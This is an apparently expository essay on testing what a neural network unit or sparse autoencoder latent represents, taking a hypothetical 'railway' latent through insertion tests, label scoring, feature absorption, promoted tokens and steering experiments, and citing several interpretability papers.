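The insertion test needs some changes before it can be used on a railway unit. A passage can contain the word "therefore" without any reasoning, so a latent that fires on an inserted "therefore" probably doesn't represent reasoning. But the word "railway" refers to a form of transport wherever it appears. The invented sentence "Add the leeks and the railway, and simmer for ten minutes" is absurd, but it does mention a railway. Both a unit that stands for rail or transport in general and a unit that detects the string "railway" should therefore fire on it.

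Firing on an inserted "railway" therefore doesn't help us choose between those readings, but a failure to fire would count against the word-form reading.

It works better to insert words that often appear in railway text but don't have to refer to a railway, such as "gauge", "platform" and "timetable". If a unit fires on "Add the leeks and the gauge" but not on "Add the leeks and the ladder", it probably responds to words that commonly appear near railway words. These words are best inserted one at a time, because all three together would make most readers think of railways, and a unit that stands for rail might fire on them for the same reason.

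Misfit uses and keyword-free descriptions are more telling than either kind of insertion. A misfit use contains a railway word, or its letters, in a sentence that has nothing to do with railways. A keyword-free description is about a tramway but avoids the usual words. These examples are invented:

| Sentence | If the unit fires | If it doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| "Halfway through the lecture on Kant, she lost her train of thought." | It probably detects the word "train" | It takes some account of context, or has learned this idiom as an exception |
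| "The cattle broke out and spent the night trampling the barley." | It probably detects the letters "tram" | It needs more than these letters, if "tram" is a separate token here |
| "Delegates voted to drop the tax pledge from the party's platform." | It probably responds to words common in railway text | It may still respond to other neighbours, such as "gauge" |
| "It glides down the middle of the street on two steel strips, drawing power from a wire overhead." | It doesn't need a word like "tram", but "steel" and "overhead" may be enough | It may need a railway word |
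| "It could not steer round the badly parked van, so everyone aboard had to wait." | It may stand for rail or for transport, if a control sentence rules out the other words | It may need railway words, or the model may not have recognised a tram |

The last sentence is the hardest test for a unit that depends on particular words. A reader can infer that the vehicle is probably a tram because it runs in the street and can't steer, but no single word identifies it as one. "Van" and "aboard" could still activate a unit for transport, or one that responds to words about travel. A suitable control would be "The postman could not squeeze round the badly parked van, so everyone indoors had to wait." If the unit fired much more strongly by the end of the tram sentence than by the end of this one, the van would not explain the difference. "Aboard" still might, so the test would also need versions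 without that word.

Misfit uses can only rule out explanations. A unit that didn't fire on any of the three could still follow a rule such as "fire on 'train' when a word about travel comes before it", which is more sophisticated than matching a string but much simpler than a concept of transport. Such a rule would fail on the example of the tram that can't steer. A unit that passed both kinds of test would be much harder to explain by its response to particular words.

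The test needs many sentences of each kind, because any one sentence can have accidental features. A language model could write several hundred, as Gemini did for the reasoning latents, and people could remove the poor ones. Unlike Gemini, the model should write the sentences without seeing how the unit responds. The share on which the unit fires would then fairly estimate how often its label fails, at least for sentences of that kind.

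### How many latents pass a test for surface rules?

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked how many latents respond to meaning instead of wording. They trained several sparse autoencoders, each with 65,536 latents, on the same layer of a Qwen model and the same billion tokens of text. Two of them, BatchTopK and Temporal, encode each token separately, as most sparse autoencoders do. The others first average the model's vectors over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk learns to reconstruct that average, Cross-Chunk learns to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both.

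Wang and colleagues picked 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and collected ten passages that strongly activated each one, all from different documents. A judge then read the passages without knowing which method had produced the latent. To pass, a latent had to meet two conditions:

- A stable concept or function explained at least six of the ten passages.
- No rule about surface form, such as a fixed phrase or a pattern of punctuation, was enough to explain them.

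Only 17.2% of the BatchTopK latents and 16.8% of the Temporal latents passed, compared with 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents. Each sample had 1,000 latents, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

About one in six latents from the ordinary kind of dictionary passed. The rest weren't necessarily word detectors, since a latent would also fail if its passages had nothing in common. A latent that someone noticed because its passages were all about railways would presumably be more likely to pass than a random one.

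The second condition could be too hard for a railway latent to meet. Nearly all text about railways contains a word like "train" or "railway", so even a latent that stood for rail might have ten passages that all contained one, and a judge could decide that the words were enough to explain the pattern. The test may also be too easy to pass if the neighbour reading is correct. If a latent fired on "gauge" in one passage, "platform" in another and a clock time in a third, no short rule about wording would cover them all, and "railways" would look like a very good explanation. Passing would be decent evidence against the word-form reading but much weaker evidence against the neighbour reading.

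Wang and colleagues also ran a test much closer to using keywords out of place and describing a concept without them. For each of five relations, including planning and backtracking, they chose one latent from each dictionary and set an activation threshold for detection. They then tested the latents on passages that expressed the relation without its usual verbal cues, and on passages that contained only the cues. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word but doesn't describe backtracking.

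The Mean-Chunk latent for backtracking detected 66% of the passages without cues. The corresponding latents from BatchTopK and Temporal detected less than 5%, even though Temporal did best on the original passages. A railway latent could likewise do very well on ordinary railway text but miss almost every description that avoids the usual words.

The combined results are less impressive. Wang and colleagues averaged the share of cue-free passages that a dictionary's latents detected and the share of cue-only passages that they correctly ignored. A latent that never fired would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and ignore every cue-only one. Both token-level methods scored lower than that, BatchTopK at 46.6% and Temporal at 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored only moderately higher, between 59.2% and 64.0%.

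Chunk-level latents also have a disadvantage for the railway question, because their activations can't show which words in a passage caused them. A latent that takes an average over a hundred tokens as input can add up many weak hints, including related words such as "platform" and "gauge", so it may be good at recognising that a passage is about railways. A keyword-free test of such a latent would have to remove these related words as well as the names of vehicles.

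### What happens when one word changes?

The tests described so far replace most of a passage, but Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed a single token. They gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models short texts followed by "The previous sentence is about" and recorded which latents were active at the end.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, only 66% to 73% of the most active latents stayed the same, depending on the model and dictionary. They also followed a few individual latents for each text, chosen for their especially high or low activations, and none of these switched on or off.

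A synonym therefore changed the overall set of latents considerably, but not whether the selected ones were active. This is mildly reassuring for someone who has labelled a strongly active latent "railways". The activation could still have fallen sharply without reaching zero. The replaced word also may not have been the one that activated the latent, so the result doesn't show that a tram latent would stay active if "tram" were changed to "streetcar".

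Li and colleagues then used a search algorithm to find the replacement token that would disturb a latent most. In Gemma 2 9B, they could switch off about 90% of the active latents they selected. They could also switch off latents with clear labels on Neuronpedia, even in the passages that activated them most strongly. One such latent responds to words like "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In the passage that activates it most strongly, a man who had been stabbed "several times" got hold of a radio and "hurled" it at a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" stopped the latent from firing on "hurled".

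Neither the word "hurled" nor the action it describes had changed, so "fires on words like 'hurled'" and "represents violent movement" are both incomplete descriptions of this latent. But "stabbed Mesozoic times" is not a natural phrase, and the algorithm was searching for the most damaging token. The result shows that an apparently irrelevant word can make a good label fail, but not that this happens often in ordinary text. It is another reason not to reject a railway label because of one sentence on which the unit doesn't fire.

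Li and colleagues also tested whether the adversarial changes removed information about the subject from the model's own activations. They trained simple classifiers on the activations to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a headline was about business. After the changes, the classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The activations still carried the information, although many of the latents had changed.

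A keyword-free test needs the same kind of check. Suppose the railway unit doesn't fire on the sentence about the badly parked van. The researcher could add "The vehicle was a" and see whether the model continues with "tram". If it does, the model can identify the tram from the description, and the unit's silence counts against both the rail and transport readings. If the model continues with "bus", it may not have identified the tram, and the result counts only against the transport reading, since a bus is transport too.

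## Does the concept cover rail, public transport or all transport?

A unit that fires on a sentence about a tram that can't steer round a parked van, but not on "train of thought", probably responds to meaning rather than wording. It could still respond only to rail, or only to trams. Testing its scope requires ordinary passages about buses, ferries and lorries instead of trick sentences.

Four labels, from narrowest to widest, cover most of the plausible answers: tram, rail, public transport and all transport. They don't nest perfectly, because a coal train is rail but not public transport. The example below avoids this problem by using only passenger services for its rail passages. In a real test, freight would help distinguish "rail" from "public transport". A unit that fires on coal trains but not on buses fits "rail", while one that fires on passenger trains and buses but not on coal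 trains fits "public transport".

Buses can separate rail from public transport, and cargo ships and private cars can separate public transport from all transport.

In this invented example, a researcher has collected 1,000 passages and chosen an activation above which the unit counts as firing:

| Passages about | Number | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 100 | 90 |
| Other public transport | 100 | 30 |
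| Other transport | 100 | 10 |
| Anything else | 700 | 2 |

The unit fires on 132 passages in total. In Huang and colleagues' sense of the terms, which many papers swap, "rail" has a precision of 90/100 and a recall of 90/132. F1 combines the two measures and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the row on trams, suppose that ten of the rail passages are about trams and that the unit fires on nine of them.

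| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Rail | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Public transport | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All transport | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Widening a label never lowers its recall but usually lowers its precision. The label "any text", for example, would have a recall of 1. F1 balances recall and precision, and here it is highest for "rail", with "public transport" slightly lower.

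These totals don't show which rail passages the unit misses. It could fire on all 90 of the other rail passages and on none of the ten about trams, and the scores for "rail" would be the same.

### The mix of passages and the threshold

The F1 scores depend on how many passages of each kind the researcher collected. In the next table, the mix of passages changes but the unit's firing rate on each kind stays the same. The highest score in each row is in bold.

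| Mix | Rail | Public transport | All transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | **0.78** | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 rail passages instead of 100 | 0.45 | **0.53** | 0.41 |
| 1,000 passages on other transport instead of 100 | 0.56 | **0.57** | 0.31 |
| 70,000 unrelated passages instead of 700 | 0.42 | **0.45** | 0.41 |
| 700,000 unrelated passages instead of 700 | 0.08 | 0.10 | **0.11** |

Each of the three labels ranks first in at least one row, although all the rows test the same unit. In the last row, over 90% of the passages on which the unit fires have nothing to do with transport and none of the labels describes it well, so the ranking hardly matters.

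The original 700 unrelated passages are too few to show which row is closest to the truth. The unit fired on two of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 1%. In a large corpus, that difference could determine whether the unit fires mostly on transport or mostly on something else. Reporting the firing rate for each kind of passage (90%, 30%, 10% and about 0.3%) and using far more unrelated text would therefore be more informative than reporting a single score.

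The threshold for firing matters just as much. Here is the same unit with the original mix and three different thresholds:

| Threshold | Rail | Other public transport | Other transport | Anything else | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Rail (F1 0.80) |
| Middle | 90 | 30 | 10 | 2 | Rail (F1 0.78) |
| Low | 99 | 90 | 75 | 30 | All transport (F1 0.89) |

Suppose a unit gives 9 on "tram", 4 on "bus" and 1 on "ship". With a threshold of 5 it would pass for a rail unit, and with a threshold of 3 for a public transport unit, so a researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could get either label. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) guard against one form of this problem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by choosing the latent and its threshold on one part of their labelled data and calculating F1 on another.

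But their procedure would still choose the best threshold for each label separately. For the invented unit, "rail" would score about 0.80 at the high threshold and "all transport" 0.89 at the low one, so both would look like good labels. The average activation on each kind of passage would describe such a unit better than any yes-or-no label.

### Concepts as sets of examples

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give this way of scoring labels a mathematical basis. They define a concept as the set of examples to which it applies, so "rail" is just the set of all inputs about rail. A latent also picks out a set, namely the inputs on which its activation is above zero. The question of whether a latent stands for rail then becomes a question of how well the two sets match. They distinguish three standards:

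- **Detection.** The latent fires on every rail passage, but it may fire on recipes too. A latent that always fires detects every concept.
- **Separation.** The latent fires on every rail passage in the data and on nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation.** The match also holds, within a stated error, for inputs outside the data.

The neuron that fires as strongly on ski lifts as on trams could separate rail from everything else in the back issues of a railway magazine. It would fail as an approximation of rail once the test included ski lifts, so the result depends on which inputs from outside the magazine a researcher tries. Zhang and colleagues mostly used artificial points in the vector space, and some of these may not correspond to anything a person could write.

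The three standards also apply to a group of latents, which counts as firing only when all its members do. In a basic sparse autoencoder, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary through the space of the model's vectors. Several boundaries together can enclose a smaller region, but if that region contains two points, it must also contain everything on the straight line between them. If the vectors for some bus passages lay between those for trams and those for intercity trains, any group of these latents that fired on both kinds of rail would also fire on those bus passages. Zhang and colleagues point out that this limit matters especially when one concept is part of another, as rail is part of transport.

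Groups can still do much better than single latents. In a test on photographs, the best single latent in one dictionary identified a fish called the tench with an F1 of 0.45, while a group of five reached 0.77. A model's dictionary could therefore pick out rail through several wider latents, none of which should be labelled "rail" by itself. Another design, Top-K, allows only a fixed number of the strongest latents to fire on each input. Across both designs, a single Top-K latent gave the best result for 12 of 15 concepts in photographs and reviews, so groups aren't always necessary.

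Looking for the best unit for a concept can give a different answer from looking for the best concept for a unit, even when both calculations are correct. If no other unit in the model scores above 0.72 for "public transport", a researcher looking for a public transport unit will choose the one in the invented example. Another researcher, who starts with that unit and tries different labels, will call it a rail unit because "rail" scores 0.78.

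Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens with overlapping clusters of artificial points. They chose the best group of latents for each cluster, then checked which cluster fitted that group best. When the latents that covered a whole cluster also completely covered another, the best fit was a different cluster from the original 80% to 83% of the time, depending on the design. This happened less than 5% of the time for clusters that lay inside another cluster's region but didn't contain one themselves. If language works similarly, a latent chosen for "transport" is much more likely than one chosen for "trams" to fit another label better.

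### Broader and narrower latents in a language model

Zhang and colleagues also tested 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on concepts that nest exactly, since every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s". They used almost 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they chose the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter.

The latent matched the letter in only 5% of cases, where a match means that at least 70% of the tokens on which it fired began with that letter. More often, it fired on nearly all the tokens that began with the letter and on many others. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to respond to a "b" near the start of a token. The label "starts with b" would be close but too narrow, just as "rail" would be for a latent that also fires on buses.

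The choice of test tokens affected which description looked best. When Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of tokens from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" 0.56. On the whole vocabulary, all the descriptions scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Equal groups inflate the score of a broad label because they include too few of the many tokens that fit it but don't activate the latent. The invented example has the same weakness, because it has no more passages about cars, lorries, aircraft and ships combined than about rail.

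The nesting mostly disappeared too. Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 pairs of a narrower concept and a broader one. Only 0.8% of the pairs had separate latents with the narrower inside the broader. In 39%, both concepts led to the same latent, and in 29%, neither latent contained the other. In nearly all the rest, the broader concept had no suitable latent.

Most of these pairs concern spelling. The nearest comparison to rail and transport comes from lists of words, such as weekdays and months within "time", though none of the lists was about transport. Of the pairs from these lists, 12% nested properly, and in 60% neither latent contained the other. That 60% fell to 13% when the researchers replaced the narrower list with a random part of the broader one. Weekdays had their own latents, but usually outside the latent for time. A dictionary could likewise have a good tram latent and a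 good transport latent that rarely fire together.

The results were better when Zhang and colleagues started from the latents instead of the human categories. They placed a latent under the smallest wider latent that fired on at least 70% of the narrower one's tokens. The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 then wrote a short rule for each latent in a pair and applied both rules to new tokens. A pair passed if the wider rule accepted the narrower latent's tokens and the narrower rule rejected the wider latent's other tokens.

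| How often the wider latent fires | Pairs tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| On less than 1% of tokens | 40 | 70% |
| On 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| On more than 10% | 37 | 3% |

Latents for Reuters and CNN, for example, lay under one for news media. But 87% of the narrower latents lay under one that fired on more than 10% of tokens, where the relation was rarely meaningful. A tram latent lying under a much wider one is therefore poor evidence that the wider one stands for transport, unless the wider one is fairly selective. The samples are small, and the tests used single tokens after a few spelling examples, so they can't show how these latents respond to meaning in ordinary sentences.

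A concept can also correspond to the overlap between two latents, meaning the tokens that activate both. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of latents that fired together far more often than chance, and a short rule described 31% of the overlaps well. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs of sorting and arranging, and their overlap was mostly verbs for adding, inserting and removing. Rail could similarly be the overlap between a latent for vehicles and one for fixed routes, and a search for a single rail latent would then find nothing.

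### How a transport latent can miss trams

Feature splitting, a well-known problem with sparse autoencoders, could produce a latent that looks like a transport latent but doesn't fire on trams. It happens when a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. A dictionary of 4,000 latents might have one for rail, while a dictionary of 65,000 might have separate latents for trams, freight, stations and steam engines, and none for rail as a whole. A researcher who labelled the station latent "railways" would wrongly expect it to fire on trams.

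In feature absorption, the broad latent remains, but a more specific latent replaces it on some inputs. This can happen because training rewards the autoencoder for using few active latents. Suppose the model's vector for a tram is the sum of a direction for transport in general and a direction for what is special about trams. The autoencoder can describe this vector with two active latents, one for each direction, or with the tram latent alone if that latent's output already includes the transport direction. In the second case, the transport latent doesn't fire on trams, though it still fires on buses, ferries and aeroplanes.

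Absorption changes what the latent represents without changing the model. "Transport except trams" would be a correct label for the latent, but that wouldn't show that the model doesn't treat trams as transport. Researchers can check for absorption with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept directly from the model's vectors. Zhang and colleagues count a case as absorption if the probe recognises the concept, the broad latents don't fire, and another active latent supplies a large part of the direction that the probe uses. For trams, researchers would train a probe on transport in general and check whether it recognises passages about trams on which the transport latent doesn't fire.

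Absorption depends heavily on how many latents the autoencoder can use at once. In the largest Top-K dictionaries, Zhang and colleagues found absorption in 22% to 32% of letter tokens when 20 to 40 latents could be active. Absorption was at most 2.4% in every Top-K dictionary that allowed 160 or more active latents.

When researchers allow many more active latents, a latent can instead respond too broadly. At 640, the main latent for a letter fired on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters. The same model could therefore appear to have a transport latent that ignores trams, one that includes them, or one that responds to many unrelated subjects, depending on how many active latents the researchers allow.

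The latent that fires on trams instead does not have to be specific to trams either. In one dictionary, the main latent for words beginning with "s" missed 682 of the test tokens, and one other latent took over 306 of them. That latent responds to "st" anywhere in a token, including "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with "s". Similarly, a latent for city streets might fire on trams, and a researcher looking for one for a narrower kind of transport would overlook it.

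Across the dictionaries, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's chosen latent missed met the test for absorption. Some of the others were Indonesian verbs whose first letter the model encodes only weakly. A transport latent may miss a rare foreign word for a tram for the same reason. Absorption is also a less likely explanation when one of the model's own neurons misses trams, because ordinary training doesn't limit how many MLP neurons can be active.

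Peng and colleagues challenge the common view that latents simply become narrower as dictionaries grow. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. The standard for a match was fairly loose, since two directions could be about 45 degrees apart, so a latent that responds to trams could match one that doesn't.

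In Peng and colleagues' results for words beginning with "a", a broad latent fires on fewer examples and then recovers as the dictionary grows. In the smallest dictionary for one of the models, one latent fired on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". In a dictionary with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent fired on 87%. The broad latent recovered in still larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones, which fits the finding that absorption is worst when few latents can be active.

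The largest dictionary also contained chains of broader and narrower latents, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. A similar chain from transport through rail to trams seems possible, at least in an embedding model. A model that predicts the next token may organise its vectors differently.

### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Another approach is to design the dictionary so that a narrow latent can't fire in place of the broad latent above it. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each broad latent its own set of 16 or 64 narrow ones. At most one latent in the set can be active, and only while the broad latent is active too. A tram latent under a rail latent could then fire only when the rail latent also fired.

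Muchane and colleagues trained these dictionaries on a billion vectors from Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. Compared with standard dictionaries, theirs reproduced the vectors more accurately, showed less absorption on the first-letter test and contained fewer duplicates for different languages. They also compared the eight strongest latents at the end of an English text with the eight strongest at the end of its French translation. On average, 8.4 latents were in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for a standard dictionary. The number would be 16 if the sets had no overlap, so over half of the strongest latents still changed with the language.

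The example closest to transport is a broad latent for airports. The narrow latents under it respond to American airports, to the size of an airport, and to the token "airport". Only the first concerns a kind of airport, and the last looks like a word detector. Similarly, a latent for marriage has narrow latents under it for engagement and divorce, which aren't kinds of marriage. The hierarchy seems to mix kinds of a thing with things often mentioned in connection with it. A rail latent in such a dictionary might have narrow latents for platforms, gauges and timetables under it, and it would still be unclear whether it stands for rail or for the things that railway texts mention.

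A tree may also be the wrong structure, because some concepts belong under more than one broader concept. In the standard dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues studied, tokens beginning with a two-letter prefix often activated the latents for both letters, so the prefix belonged under both. Trams similarly belong under both rail transport and city traffic. A dictionary that allows each narrow latent only one broad latent must either place trams under one of these or learn two tram latents. If its only tram latent were under city traffic, the built-in rule would not stop the rail latent from missing trams.

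### Patterns without a name

The right label for a unit may not be a familiar category. Zhang and colleagues discuss two works on this possibility. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* that machines have some concepts that people lack, and propose inventing words for them. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that many neurons that seem polysemantic detect one coherent pattern. For example, Cammarata interprets a neuron in an image network that fires on both cats and cars as a detector of a shape they share.

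A unit might fire on trains, trams, ski lifts and the lifts in tall buildings, but not on buses or ships. The label "rail" would be too narrow because it leaves out the lifts, and "transport" would be too broad because it includes buses and ships. "Vehicles that cannot leave a fixed path" would fit every case. A researcher who missed that label might call the unit polysemantic and label it "railways; also skiing". The transit latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fires on bridges, tunnels and wormholes, could be a similar case if it responds to ways across an obstacle.

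I think this view is plausible, but it is too easy to defend. People can find something in common between almost any four things, so if patterns without a name count, a researcher can always claim that a unit has one. Defining concepts as sets doesn't prevent this, because every latent perfectly matches the set of inputs on which it fires, and that set would already be a concept.

The claim becomes useful when it predicts something a list wouldn't. The rule about fixed paths predicts that the unit will also fire on text about roller coasters, even though nobody used such text to find the rule. The description "trains, trams, ski lifts and lifts in buildings" gives no reason to expect this. If the unit didn't fire on roller coasters, cable cars or funiculars, the list would be the better description and the unit would look polysemantic. The researcher has to write down the rule before seeing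 these results and keep it short, because a rule with enough exceptions can fit any result.

Many rules fail such a test. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku write rules of at most 20 words for a random sample of latents. It found a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% had one that worked on new tokens. Asking a language model whether a pattern made sense could not replace the test. The model judged that the overlap between two latents captured what they had in common for 38% of the overlaps that had a good rule and 37% of the others.

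A pattern that nobody can put into words can still be tested, though it is harder. Researchers could show people some passages on which the unit fires and some on which it doesn't, then ask them to predict its response to others. They could also train a classifier to make these predictions, but not on the model's own vectors, because it might then just learn the unit's input weights. Either way, the examples should leave out one whole category, such as ski lifts. If someone who has seen only trains, trams and lifts in buildings can predict that the unit fires on ski lifts, there is probably a real pattern. If nobody can predict this better than chance, the unit might still follow a pattern that people can't see, but the researchers would have no evidence for it.

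## Does the model use the neuron when it writes about transport?

A neuron could pass all the tests so far without affecting what the model writes, or the model could use it only to link "tram" to "stop". Researchers can calculate some of a neuron's effects from its output weights and find others by changing its value while the model runs.

### What a list of promoted tokens leaves out

Promoted tokens, which supplied much of the evidence about the railway latents on Neuronpedia, come from the output weights alone. At its last step, a model compares the vector it has computed for the latest token with a stored output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher that token's score as the next one. A unit with activation a and output weights u adds a · u to the model's vector, so it changes the score of token v by roughly

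a × (u · e_v)

where e_v is the stored output vector for v. Sorting the vocabulary by u · e_v gives the list.

In an invented example, each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. If u is (2, 1), "stop" is (1, 1) and "soup" is (−1, 1), then the dot product with u is 3 for "stop" and −1 for "soup". With an activation of 0.5, the unit raises the logit of "stop" by 2 relative to "soup", which multiplies the odds of "stop" over "soup" by e², or about 7.4.

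The formula is approximate because it rescales only the neuron's contribution to the model's vector, while the model rescales the whole vector before the comparison. In Llama, a neuron's activation can also be negative, so a neuron that has a strongly negative activation on text about trains promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list.

A bigger problem is that the calculation skips all the later layers. In "The tram pulled up at the", a neuron that fires on "tram" directly affects only the prediction of the word after "tram". It can influence the prediction of "stop" at the end only if attention in a later layer carries information from "tram" to the final "the".

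Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured part of this route. They calculated how each latent's output would affect the next layer's attention, an effect that the tokens it promotes would not reveal. A latent can change what its own token attends to, or it can make later tokens attend more to that token. They then removed latents that looked specialised for one of these roles. In the median pair, removing a latent of the first kind changed the attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent did. For the second kind, the change was at least 9 times as large.

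The list of promoted tokens is also less informative in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early latents promoted a coherent group of tokens by Liu and Deng's standard, while over half of those in the last layer did. For early latents, it was more informative to compare the input weights with the model's stored token vectors, which shows which tokens activate a latent. An early railway latent could therefore be labelled correctly even if the tokens it promotes don't fit its label. Lists for individual neurons are even less reliable. Liu and Deng point out that when OpenAI tried to explain neurons by their promoted tokens, the explanations generally did worse than OpenAI's baseline.

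### Does "semantic" mean more than similar spelling?

Liu and Deng also use promoted tokens to sort latents into "semantic" and "non-semantic" ones. A semantic latent has to pass three tests:

- Its ten most promoted tokens are similar in spelling.
- The model's stored vectors for those ten tokens are similar.
- Its effect is concentrated on a few of its hundred most promoted tokens.

The cutoff for each test is the median in one chosen layer, so half of that layer's latents pass each test. In Gemma 2 9B, an average of 26% of latents per layer pass all three. Looser cutoffs raise this to as much as 51% and stricter ones lower it to as little as 10%, but the pattern across layers stays much the same.

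Liu and Deng require the promoted tokens to have similar spellings, which seems a strange requirement for meaning, because they expect most of the tokens to be variants of one word, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". To measure similarity, they count the single-letter changes needed to turn one token into another, divide by the length of the longer token, and subtract the result from 1. If each token starts with a space, as whole words usually do, "train", "trains", "Train" and "Trains" have an average similarity of 0.81. The same calculation gives only 0.23 for "ferry", "taxis", "subway", "flights" and "buses", which are tokens promoted by the Neuronpedia latent labelled "methods of transportation".

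Liu and Deng print eight randomly chosen latents that passed, with spelling scores from 0.29 to 0.47. The transport latent could therefore easily fail, depending on the rest of its ten tokens, even though it fits the transport interpretation better than any latent that promotes only forms of "train".

One of the eight promotes "Ex", "EX", "exh" and other tokens that have little in common except their letters. Another promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold", which clearly belong together by meaning. But its list also contains "Freezer", "freezing", "frozen", "refrigeration" and "refrigerated", and these similar spellings help it pass. So the class favours spelling variants but does not consist only of them.

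A language model's judgments of the lists agreed closely with the classification. However, the comparison included only latents that had passed all three tests or failed all three. It would have left out a latent that promoted ferries, taxis and buses but failed only on spelling.

The promoted tokens do at least correspond to real effects. Liu and Deng removed semantic latents where they fired most strongly and measured how much the score of each one's top promoted token changed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 when they removed a non-semantic latent at the same place. Part of this gap comes from the design, because they measured the semantic latent's top token in both cases and matched the two latents on the size of their output weights but apparently not on activation. A latent at its peak would have more effect than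 one that was only slightly active at the same token.

### Swapping a tram for a ferry

An interchange intervention can include the neuron's effects through later layers, but the prompts have to distinguish between interpretations of the neuron. For example, a researcher could use the invented prompts "The tram runs on" and "The ferry runs on". The researcher first checks that the model scores "rails" higher than "water" after the first prompt and lower after the second. Either prompt could also continue with "electricity" or "Sundays", so the difference between the scores for "rails" and "water" is a better measure than the model's top answer.

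Next, the researcher runs the ferry prompt and records the unit's value at "ferry" and at the two tokens after it. The model then reads the tram prompt with those values in the corresponding places. Two similar swaps help to interpret the result:

| Swap | Rail unit | General transport unit | Detector of the word "tram" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry's value into "The tram runs on" | "Rails" loses ground to "water" | No change | "Rails" loses ground to "water" |
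| Ferry's value into "The streetcar runs on" | "Rails" loses ground to "water" | No change | No change |
| Baker's value into "The ferry stopped to pick up" | No change | "Passengers" becomes less likely | No change |

Swapping the value of a general transport unit between the tram and ferry prompts should not change the model's choice between rails and water. The unit carries only what trams and ferries have in common, so its value should be about the same in both prompts. Even a small difference would not favor either answer, since both fit a form of transport. If the swap did change the choice, the unit would be carrying something more specific than transport.

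Swapping the value of a unit that the model never uses would also leave the choice unchanged. The third swap, with a value from "The baker stopped to pick up", distinguishes such a unit from a general transport unit. It removes the information that the ferry is a form of transport, so "passengers" should become less likely if the model relies on the unit for that information.

The first swap cannot distinguish a rail unit from a detector of the word "tram", because both are active on "tram" and inactive on "ferry". The second swap can, because a "tram" detector is already inactive on "streetcar", so its activation cannot fall.

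*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies facts about cities using RAVEL, a benchmark with a stricter standard. Inserting values from a prompt about Tokyo should change the model's completion of "The city of Paris is located in the country of" from "France" to "Japan", but leave its answers about the language and continent of Paris unchanged. The equivalent for transport would be to change "rails" to "water" without changing the model's answer about whether the vehicle carries passengers. Lowering a single rail unit would probably not do this, because it would make the model less likely to write "rails" without favoring "water" as the replacement.

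### Steering without being misled by one word

In a steering test, a researcher could raise the neuron's activation while the model continues neutral openings such as "On Saturday the family decided to", and count the mentions of trains, trams, buses, ferries and aeroplanes. If the neuron stands for rail, mostly trains and trams should be mentioned more often, whereas if it stands for transport in general, all of these should be.

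In a steering test, a word detector could look like a rail unit. If steering only makes the word "train" more likely, the model will eventually write it and then continue writing about railways, as it would after any sentence that mentions a train. The researcher can repeat the test while preventing the model from writing the tokens the unit promotes. If the text still turns to railways, for instance because someone catches the 8.15 to Leeds, the unit influences more than those words.

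The researcher also needs to steer the model equally strongly with some unrelated neurons, to see how often transport comes up anyway. The steering strength should stay within the neuron's normal range, which the steering experiment on reasoning latents exceeded.

The neuron should be tested on more than one prompt, because the same change can have different effects in different sentences. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few latents had effects in one consistent direction. The effects were more regular for latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, than for latents involved in operations such as copying, but even the more regular effects usually spread over several directions.

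The unit could still stand for transport if its effects vary in this way. A transport unit should make "stop" more likely after "The tram pulled up at the" and "ticket" more likely after "At the station she bought a". A unit that raised the same few tokens in every sentence would look more like a predictor of those words. The researcher therefore needs to predict which tokens the unit should make more likely in each prompt.

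### Small groups of neurons, and one that matters alone

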